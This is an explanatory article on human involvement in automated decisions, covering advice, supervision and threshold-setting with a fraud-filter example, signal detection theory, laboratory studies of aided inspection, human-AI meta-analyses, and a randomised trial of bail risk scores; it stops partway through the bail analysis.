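# Human involvement in automated systems: advice, supervision, parameter-setting and "meaningful human involvement"

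## The four kinds of involvement and how they are measured

Human involvement in automated systems is the part people play in decisions and actions that a machine carries out wholly or partly by itself. For example, a radiologist reads scans that software has marked, a driver supervises a car that steers itself, and a bank manager sets the score below which software rejects loan applications. Much of the research began with aircraft and weapons. The subject now matters to lawyers too, because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

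People take part in three practical ways. With advice, the machine gives a signal, score or recommendation, and a person makes the decision. Under supervision with intervention, the machine acts by default while a person watches and can stop it, correct it or take over. In parameter-setting, a person sets thresholds, limits or goals in advance, and the machine then uses them to decide individual cases.

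Laws and policies add a fourth expression, "meaningful human involvement", which is a standard for advice, supervision and parameter-setting rather than a separate kind of work. To meet it, the person must have a real influence on the decision and not merely be present when it is made.

### One fraud filter in three modes

The payments company Stripe sells businesses a fraud filter called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 to 74 means elevated risk and a score of 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk ones through. A business can involve a person at several points in this process.

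Radar's score serves as advice when a person decides whether to collect a payment. A business can authorise a card payment and collect ("capture") the money later. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* explains that when Radar sends an uncaptured payment to review, approving the review does not collect the money. Someone still has to click a Capture button, unless the business has automated that step. An employee who sees a score of 68 might check the delivery address or ring the customer before clicking, so the score is one input to the decision.

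More often the payment has already gone through when the employee sees it. Stripe's *Review payments* describes a queue in which the reviewer can approve such a payment, refund it, or refund it and mark it as fraudulent. This is supervision, because the filter keeps running even if the reviewer is away for a week. A refund here is an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation or action. Overriding a block works less well. A business that finds a good customer among the blocked payments can add that customer to an allow list, but this only keeps Radar from blocking later attempts, and Stripe does not retry the original payment.

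For parameter-setting, Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes three presets, from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue". Before switching presets, a business sees an estimate, based on its last four months of payments, of how much fraud the new setting would stop and how many payments it would accept. A business can also set its own blocking threshold for one of the controls and test it on past payments. After that, no one has to review individual payments. The threshold can also change without human action, because an optional control tightens it when Radar detects a wave of fraud and relaxes it afterwards.

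In all of these arrangements, Stripe holds the business responsible for the payments it accepts, whether or not anyone looked at them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. The business has the same duties in every mode, but its contribution can range from deciding each sale to almost nothing.

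The standard of meaningfulness addresses that gap. An employee who clicks Capture on everything in the queue, after a few seconds on each item, fits the description of advice but adds only delay. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (the person can find out what matters about the case), causal power (the person can change what the system does or its effects), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who sees only the score lacks epistemic access. One who cannot issue refunds lacks causal power, and one whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may well lack the right intentions. The conditions also apply to parameter-setting, since a manager who picks a threshold without seeing what it would block is guessing. Data protection law has its own tests of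 meaningfulness, which overlap with these.

### Gates, switches and limits set beforehand

A person involved in an automated system is usually said to be "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. The term can therefore describe both someone labelling photographs and someone approving a missile launch.

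*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a causal test. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces decisions by default, without anyone outside it intervening, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

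Under this test, a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. If a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects within the hour, that person has a switch, even if the system is labelled as only making recommendations. A supervisor who watches closely and rightly does nothing makes no causal difference to that output, although they would have corrected a bad one. A supervisor who does step in is as necessary to that one outcome as any gate. Across all cases, however, a gate is necessary for every outcome, while a switch is necessary only for those the person changes.

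Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by its timing. Under synchronous control, a person can intervene in a decision before it takes effect. This includes a batch of decisions held overnight for a reviewer, because none of them has taken effect yet. Asynchronous control comes afterwards, as in a weekly audit, and shapes what the system does next. Anticipatory control consists of limits set before the system runs. Any design choice limits later behaviour, so they require that the limits concern a live system in a particular deployment and that the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A threshold that a business can test and change whenever it likes meets these conditions, but one that a manufacturer has permanently fixed counts only as design.

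The practical modes map onto this scheme as follows.

| Mode | Causal role | In the fraud filter | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gate (in the loop) | An employee clicks Capture | Nobody collects the money |
| Supervision with intervention | Switch (on the loop) | A reviewer refunds a processed payment | The payment stands |
| Parameter-setting | Anticipatory control (on the loop) | The business sets the blocking threshold | The filter runs on the existing threshold |

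The fit is good but not perfect. The reviewer is asynchronous because a refund comes after the payment has taken effect, but the refund also undoes an individual payment rather than only shaping later ones. If the goods are still in the warehouse, the same reviewer has synchronous control over the shipment. The classification therefore depends on which process is being classified, as Baum and Laux accept. Periodic review is easier to classify. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month field study, applies Baum and Laux's taxonomy to its own setting and classes it as asynchronous.

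Their example of a self-driving car shows that one system can mix the roles, so there is no single answer to whether the car has a human in the loop. The car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It picks routes around traffic by itself, but the driver can overrule it, so the driver is a switch for routing. In an emergency, it brakes faster than anyone could react, so the driver has no meaningful real-time control over braking. But if the driver can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance of the brakes, perhaps within a range fixed by law, that is anticipatory control.

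A person in a mixed role, who must act for the process to run, is part of that process and may lack the distance to judge it. They are also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Baum and Laux suggest placing a separate overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show the operator where independent benchmarks disagree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure, in which oversight is a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening around the task. One person may work both in the task and in the cycle, and an operator who detects a risk but cannot deal with it can pass it to another layer, such as the developer.

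Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and able to reduce risk. They argue that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a gate who approves everything. That seems right, but with a gate, unlike a switch, nothing happens when the person is absent. This protects people if the task is launching a missile but endangers them if it is emergency braking.

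A person's causal position does not determine how independent their judgement is, so Baum and Laux treat independence as a separate dimension. In a complementary arrangement, the person could have reached the same judgement by other means, while in a hybrid one the judgement depends on how the machine represents the case. They give the example of an intensive-care doctor who oversees an early-warning system. Over months of use, the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions. The doctor can still overrule any alert, but is a less useful check on the system than before.

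### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is older but still the common reference point in engineering. It gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Radar does the first two stages in every arrangement above. In the capture arrangement a person does the other two, and with the default blocking rule Radar does all four.

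A level on this scale records how much authority the machine has, but not what the person contributes, for two reasons. The first is that the scale treats a change of kind as a change of degree. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux point out that this changes the person's role from gate to switch, but the scale counts it as one step like any other.

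The other reason is that an operator's authority doesn't always match their influence on the outcome. Douer and Meyer modelled two versions of an automated weapon, one that fires at a suspected target only if the operator authorises it and one that fires unless the operator aborts. Using an entropy-based measure, they found that the human contributed equally to the outcome in both. The operator weighs the same information and makes the same choice either way, and the versions differ only in which choice requires pressing something. The result assumes a perfectly rational operator and ignores time, and real operators are surely more likely to let a default stand. Still, it shows that the level alone is a poor guide to how much the operator contributes. Two people at the same level can also contribute very different amounts if one has independent information and the other has only the machine's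 output.

To know what a person adds, one has to know how well the person and the machine can each tell the cases apart. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) reviewed quantitative models of this sort alongside levels of automation and called for research to integrate the two approaches.

### Signal detection theory

The standard tool for this purpose is signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1940s to describe decisions under uncertainty. It applies to any detector, human or mechanical, used to determine whether an event is present. When the event is fraud, the filter's decision has four possible outcomes. A hit is a fraud that the filter flags, and a miss is one it lets pass. A false alarm is an honest payment that the filter flags, and a correct rejection is one it lets pass. The hit rate is the share of frauds that the filter flags, and the false-alarm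 rate is the share of honest payments it flags.

The theory assumes that the detector receives evidence of some strength in each case. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses the common version, in which the strength of evidence follows a bell curve for honest payments and another of the same width, centred higher, for frauds. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. As d′ grows, the curves overlap less and errors become rarer.

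If the curves overlap, the detector also needs a threshold, or criterion, and reports that the event is present when the evidence is stronger than that. Lowering the threshold catches more frauds but also stops more honest customers. Raising it does the reverse. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its ROC curve, and only a change in d′ moves it to a different one.

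Both quantities follow from observed rates. If z turns a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

A filter that catches 90% of frauds and flags 10% of honest payments has d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56.

Where should the threshold go? Let p be the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. The net cost of a miss is how much worse a miss is than a hit, and the net cost of a false alarm is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection. For a given strength of evidence, let f₁ be the height of the fraud curve and f₀ the height of the honest curve. Flagging the payment pays when the expected loss from letting it pass is larger than the expected loss from stopping it:

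p × f₁ × (net cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × f₀ × (net cost of a false alarm).

Rearranged, this becomes a rule about the ratio f₁/f₀, which measures how much more typical the evidence is of fraud than of an honest payment. The detector should flag a payment when that ratio exceeds

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (net cost of a false alarm / net cost of a miss).

This is the optimal criterion, "beta-star", which sets how much evidence a detector should treat as sufficient. It rises as the event becomes rarer and falls as people judge misses to be more serious. It does not depend on the detector's sensitivity.

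The base rate also affects what share of the alarms are true. Suppose that 1% of payments are fraudulent and the filter has the 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate from above. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are frauds, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 honest payments, which is 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are therefore true. A reviewer who works through the queue will find an honest customer eleven times out of twelve, even though the filter classifies 90% of all payments correctly.

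Real fraud is rarer still. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which uses figures from payment firms across Europe, found that fraud made up 0.016% of card payments by number in the first half of 2024 and 0.014% in the second. At 0.015%, the same filter would raise roughly 740 false alarms for each true one. Fraud may be more common among the payments a filter screens than among those that go through, but hardly enough to make a 10% false-alarm rate workable.

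A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fraud. The table applies the formula for β* to the same filter, with d′ at 2.56 and 1% fraud, for different assumptions about how bad a miss is.

| Net cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β* | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 | 8% |
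| 10 times | 9.9 | 65 | 35 | 146 | 9,754 | 31% |
| Equal | 99 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 9,890 | 75% |

A filter that produces a queue in which 92% of the alarms are false is set correctly if a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If a missed fraud costs only ten times as much, the business should accept 25 more missed frauds to spare 844 honest customers a false alarm.

People move their own thresholds less than this. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments, and studies of industrial inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection, in which people adjusted too little to the base rate and the consequences of errors. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta". When an event is rare and missing it is not especially harmful, people therefore raise too many false alarms.

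The theory is hard to apply outside a laboratory, because counting the four outcomes requires knowing the truth about each case. When a filter blocks a payment, nobody may ever learn whether the payment was legitimate. Stripe therefore alters the reported risk score for a small subset of payments, which lets it measure the filter's false-positive rate and its recall (another name for the hit rate).

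The table also shows the limit of parameter-setting. A person who sets the threshold can choose any row, or a point between rows, but no threshold will yield 90 hits with only 10 false alarms. That would take a higher d′, which means better evidence. A reviewer can supply some of that evidence by getting information the filter lacks, for instance by phoning the customer.

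## Advice: an inspector helped by an alarm

A reviewer who phones the customer about a flagged payment has two sources of evidence, the flag and the call. Most laboratory research on advice uses a simpler version of this situation. An inspector has to decide whether a part is faulty. An automatic tester has already measured the part and shows a red light if it detected a fault and a green light if it did not. The inspector sees both the part and the light, and makes the final decision.

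### Two thresholds

The best inspector uses one threshold without the tester and two with it, one for each light, because the light changes the odds that the part is faulty. After a red light, the base rate in the formula for β* is the share of red-lit parts that are faulty. That share is higher than the share among all parts, so the inspector should reject the part on weaker evidence. The share is lower among green-lit parts, so after a green light the inspector should require stronger evidence.

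Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of both changes:

after a red light, β = β* × (tester's false-alarm rate / tester's hit rate)

after a green light, β = β* × (1 − tester's false-alarm rate) / (1 − tester's hit rate).

Meyer and Kuchar work through an example in which the inspector and the tester both have a d′ of 1 and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Their figures imply that half of all cases are faults. They measure cutoffs from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so a cutoff equals (ln β)/d′. The tester's own cutoff is −0.3, so it shows red for 79% of faulty parts and 42% of good ones. The inspector's best cutoffs are as follows.

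| Light | Chance that the part is faulty | β | Inspector's best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tester | 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Red | 65% | 0.27 | −1.321 |
| Green | 27% | 1.37 | 0.313 |

Working alone, this inspector would catch 88% of the faulty parts and reject 58% of the good ones. With the tester and two thresholds, the inspector still catches 88% but rejects only 45% of the good ones.

The factor by which the light should multiply β depends only on the tester's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the consequences of errors or the inspector's skill. But an inspector with a low d′ has to move the cutoff further to produce the same change in β. People who are bad at a task should therefore let the light influence them more, though the experiments below show that it is hard to get them to do so.

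### How good the pair can be

To find the best that a person and a binary aid can do together, Meyer and Kuchar varied the aid's cutoff, gave the person the two ideal thresholds for each setting, and kept the setting with the highest joint d′. They then found a formula that comes close to the results:

best joint d′ ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 dH dA),

where dH is the person's d′ and dA is the aid's. If the aid passed on its full reading instead of a yes or no, the joint d′ could reach √(dH² + dA²). The subtracted term is therefore roughly the price of reducing a measurement to a light.

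| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best joint d′, computed | Formula | With the aid's full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

An inspector and an alarm gain most from working together when they are about equally good. If faulty and good parts are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, two detectors that are each right 69% of the time can reach about 74% together. An alarm with a d′ of 2 is right 84.1% of the time, and adding an inspector with a d′ of 1 raises this to 84.8% at best. The inspector would have to check a thousand parts to add about seven correct decisions.

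The formula is an approximation. When one detector's d′ is less than 0.3 times the other's, the formula gives a joint d′ below that of the better detector, although an ideal user could always ignore the worse one. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to a later experiment, points out that the formula also applies only if the aid's cutoff is the best one for the pair.

The assumptions behind the computed values are more important. Besides the usual bell curves, Meyer and Kuchar assume that cases are independent, that all judgements are yes or no, and that the person's costs and benefits match the system's and do not depend on what the aid indicated. They also assume that an alarm does not change the quality of the person's own evidence. That may be false, because an experiment they cite suggests that people look more carefully after an alarm.

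The model's most important assumption is that the two sources of information are independent once one knows whether the part is faulty. The inspector is then no more likely to miss a faulty part that the tester missed than one that it caught. This is plausible if the tester measures electrical resistance and the inspector looks for cracks. If both examine the same photograph, a blurred one will probably cause both to make mistakes, and the inspector's agreement then adds less than it seems to. Meyer and Kuchar accept that aids and operators often receive correlated information, so their values are probably too high for most real systems. On the other hand, the model leaves out effort, and an aid that adds nothing to accuracy may still be worth having if it makes the work easier.

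### Too much trust and too little

An ideal user never does worse with an aid than without one. For other users, Meyer and Kuchar treat trust as the distance between the two thresholds a person uses (measured in the logarithm of β), divided by the ideal distance. At a ratio of 0 the person ignores the aid, at 1 they use it perfectly, and at very high values they do whatever it indicates. The person and the aid do better together than either does alone only within a range between these extremes, and that range is often narrow.

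The same model shows how easily people can miss that range. Suppose again that faults and good parts are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. An inspector with a d′ of 1 uses a poor tester with a d′ of 0.5 but trusts it as if its d′ were 1.5. Their joint d′ falls to 0.86, so the inspector would do better without the tester.

A person who gives good advice too little weight loses little when they are more accurate than the adviser, but a good deal when they are less accurate. Suppose an inspector moves each threshold only half as far as the light warrants. If the inspector has a d′ of 1 and the tester a d′ of 2, the joint d′ is 1.86, which is lower than the tester's alone. If those values are swapped, the joint d′ is 2.12, which is still higher than the inspector's alone.

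### What people do in the laboratory

People give good advice too little weight. In experiments by J. D. Ingleby in 1974, which Meyer and Kuchar review, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely to be there. They used different thresholds with and without the cue, but the thresholds differed less than they should have. The exception was a highly valid cue, which led participants to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound was still the more informative of the two. In 1977, G. A. Murrell's participants searched 16 lines for one with a longer segment, and a cue helped them only when it showed them where to look.

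Later experiments came closer to factory inspection. In two studies from 2001, participants ran a simulated production process with a red or green warning light. They gave more weight to better warnings, though generally less than was ideal. They still responded to the light when it had no connection with the state of the process. A 2013 study by Botzer, Meyer and Parmet asked people to sort items on a screen into intact and faulty ones. Participants again adjusted too little to the quality of the cue, and they did not rely on the cue more when the items were harder to see. People therefore seem to trust useless aids too much and good ones too little.

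In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how much this hurts performance. In three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 people, participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, when the split was only 52 to 48. Before each image, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave its verdict, and participants were correctly told that it was right 93% of the time. They had 50 practice trials with the aid and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

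In the first experiment, unaided participants recognised 82% of the orange images and mistook 14% of the blue ones for orange. With the aid, they improved to 90% and 10%. If they had always followed the aid, they would have scored about 93% and 7%.

Bartlett and McCarley then compared the participants' d′ with the d′ that various ways of combining the two judgements would have achieved. Over all three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54, but participants still fell well short of most of these benchmarks.

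| Way of combining the judgements | Participants' d′ compared with it |
|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of the aid's full reading | 1.00 lower |
| Two ideal thresholds | 0.69 lower |
| The better of the two decides every case | 0.29 lower |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time, at random | 0.11 lower (borderline) |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 0.27 higher |

In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. This number could have helped a great deal, but participants who saw it did no better than those who saw only a colour. Even a crude rule, such as overruling the aid only when the number was low, would have made some use of it.

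Participants' thresholds moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, to −0.54 and 0.60 where the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. The data fit equally well with a rival account, in which people who disagree with the aid defer to it at random, each with their own fixed probability. An override is much stronger evidence of a machine error if people shift their thresholds than if they defer at random, because people who shift their thresholds overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards shifted thresholds on grounds of plausibility, since the random account works only if people have no common tendency at all, with some almost always deferring and others almost never. They suggest testing the two accounts at different levels of signal strength.

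The participants were mostly young adults in 45-minute sessions with little at stake. But adding a points system in the third experiment made no clear difference, and other studies have found similar results. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people who compared faces with a machine's help also came closest to the least efficient ways of combining judgements.

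People waste more of an aid's advice when the advice is better. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people made nearly ideal use of an aid that was close to guessing, and very poor use of a reliable one. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) also varied task difficulty, and found that its 127 participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which people should rely on the aid most. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found that participants who were poor at a classification task also underused a system that was much better at it.

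A diagnostic aid may help professionals less than novices. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had an average detection sensitivity (d′) of 2.31, compared with 1.32 for novices. The aid improved the novices' detection but made no significant difference to the screeners'. The screeners may have discounted good advice, or the aid may have given them little information they didn't already have. The difference between the two groups' gains also just missed statistical significance.

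### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

An inspector can trust the red light without trusting the green one. Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance*, and not acting or taking precautions when there is no alarm *reliance*. Compliance is measured by how far the inspector's threshold drops below its unaided level after an alarm, and reliance by how far it rises above that level when there is no alarm. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the ideal inspector has a compliance of 0.63 and a reliance of 1.01.

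In theory, compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance only on the share of all-clears that are correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3, much as a screener searches luggage for a weapon. A red or green cue came before each image. For half the students, 90% of the red cues were correct, while the share of correct green cues was either 75% or 95%. For the other half, 90% of the green cues were correct and the share of correct red cues varied.

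As the theory predicts, compliance did not depend on how good the green cues were. But reliance depended on how good the red cues were, which the theory does not predict. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, the students made no measurable use of the green ones, even though 90% of those were correct. When only 5% of the red cues were wrong, the students did rely on the green ones. False alarms had made them distrust the system even when it gave no alarm. In all conditions, the students' d′ with the cues was lower than that of the cues alone. For example, in the groups with the better cues, it was 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second, whereas obeying the cues would have given 3.03.

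In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The students had to press a key when the reading left its safe range. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. Of these two aids, one gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures, and the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

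| Aid | d′ for gauge failures | Seconds to respond to a failure, after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |

Students whose aid sometimes missed failures reacted to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms reduced trust in both the aid's alarms and its silence. Students whose aid gave false alarms checked the gauge before reacting to an alarm, which is reasonable. But they also kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure, and they steered worse as a result. They would have detected failures better with no aid.

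Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and lower people's general opinion of the machine. Wiczorek and colleagues made the two equally visible by showing a cue on every trial and giving feedback afterwards, but the asymmetry remained. They think people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and so give up reliance as soon as the alarm seems unreliable. Whatever the cause, a designer who lowers an alarm's threshold to avoid misses should expect users to check more when it is silent, as well as when it sounds.

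### Combinations of people and AI

In practice, advice is often more detailed than a light, and many tasks are more complicated than sorting parts. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether the laboratory pattern holds more widely. They gathered 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

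Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Across 370 effect sizes expressed this way, combinations of a person and a machine did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly biased against combinations, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate the winner's true performance. It is still the relevant comparison for somebody deciding whether to combine a person and a machine or use only one.

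The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. That may be so, but the two-threshold model can explain the pattern without assuming it. An inspector who always moves the thresholds half as far as they should will do better with a weaker tester than alone, but with a stronger tester, the pair will do worse than the tester alone.

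An experiment they describe shows both outcomes with the same design and the same AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With independent errors and an even split of fake and real reviews, the model puts the best possible result at about 73%, so people this close to guessing could add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy, and in practice they lowered it by four points. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. For a two-way choice with an aid that gives only a yes or no, the model predicts at most about 84%. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on the type of image in front of them. This information, which an ordinary alarm does not give, may explain part of the difference.

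In tasks where people chose among fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not reliably different from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer made no significant difference overall.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic, because the experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. The typical study had about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, humans and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In the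 other conditions they scored below it (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI explained its answers, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help only people who can find out whether it was any good. But no study varied feedback experimentally, and the 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had practice and feedback on every trial and still performed worse than their aid, so feedback alone is unlikely to be enough.

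The problem persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. People gained most when the AI was better than they were, and the 2024 analysis found that this is also when they held the AI back. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving AI advice to a human decision-maker will therefore probably keep looking successful if the results are compared only with those of unaided people.

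The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both judged the whole task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to be strong evidence of a benefit. The newer finding draws on more studies but is exploratory. The division was not assigned at random across experiments, so those that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

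## Advice: judges given risk scores before bail decisions

A judge who decides on bail often never finds out whether the decision was right, unlike the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go free until the case ends, and on what conditions. The person has not yet been convicted, so judges are supposed to detain them only if there is a serious risk that they will miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime. A pretrial risk score estimates those risks from records of past defendants.

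### What the judge sees

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to their judges. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns these predictions into a recommendation, using a threshold chosen partly according to how much risk the jurisdiction is willing to accept.

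The judge gets a printout with the ratings, the inputs and the recommendation, and can follow, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge also has other information, which in Dane County, Wisconsin, includes a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes tell the judge how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there.

### The Dane County trial

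Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of such scores in real bail hearings. It ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and court staff gave the judge the printout only if the last digit was even. The judge then chose between a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the person must deposit money to get out.

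The analyses so far cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial. According to The Good Men Project, a single judge heard these cases, so the results may not apply well to other judges.

The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without scores and to 705 of the 948 in the group with them. These similar rates don't show that the judge ignored the scores. Staff had calculated the recommendation in every case, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could compare it with the judge's decision in both groups.

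| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The printout made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two shifts cancelled out. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge gave a signature bond to 57% of people without seeing the score and 48% after seeing it. When it recommended a signature bond, the shares were 85% and 89%. Even with the printout, the judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, usually to be more lenient. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

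### Selective labels

It is harder to find out whether the decisions got better. In signal detection terms, the event to detect is a new crime that the person would commit if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond, the court record later shows whether the decision was a miss or a correct rejection. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond, because they either stay in jail or go free with money at stake, which can affect their behaviour.

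This is the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Looking only at released defendants would be misleading. A judge who released only the safest would have an excellent record among them, but the data would not show how many others the judge had detained unnecessarily.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to get around this. Some share of all defendants would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows that share, but it should be the same in both groups, because only the case number separated them. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which is a correct rejection, or cash bail, which is a false alarm. In each group, therefore,

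correct rejections + false alarms = the same unknown share.

If the score raises correct rejections by one percentage point, it must lower false alarms by one point. The record shows correct rejections, so researchers can calculate the change in false alarms even though the number of false alarms remains unknown. The 2020 counts for new crimes illustrate this.

| Share of all cases in the group | Score withheld | Score shown | Change, in points |
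|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (miss) | 22.38% | 21.31% | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct rejection) | 52.39% | 53.06% | +0.67 |
| Unnecessary cash bail (false alarm) | unknown | unknown | −0.67 |
| All errors | unknown | unknown | −1.74 |

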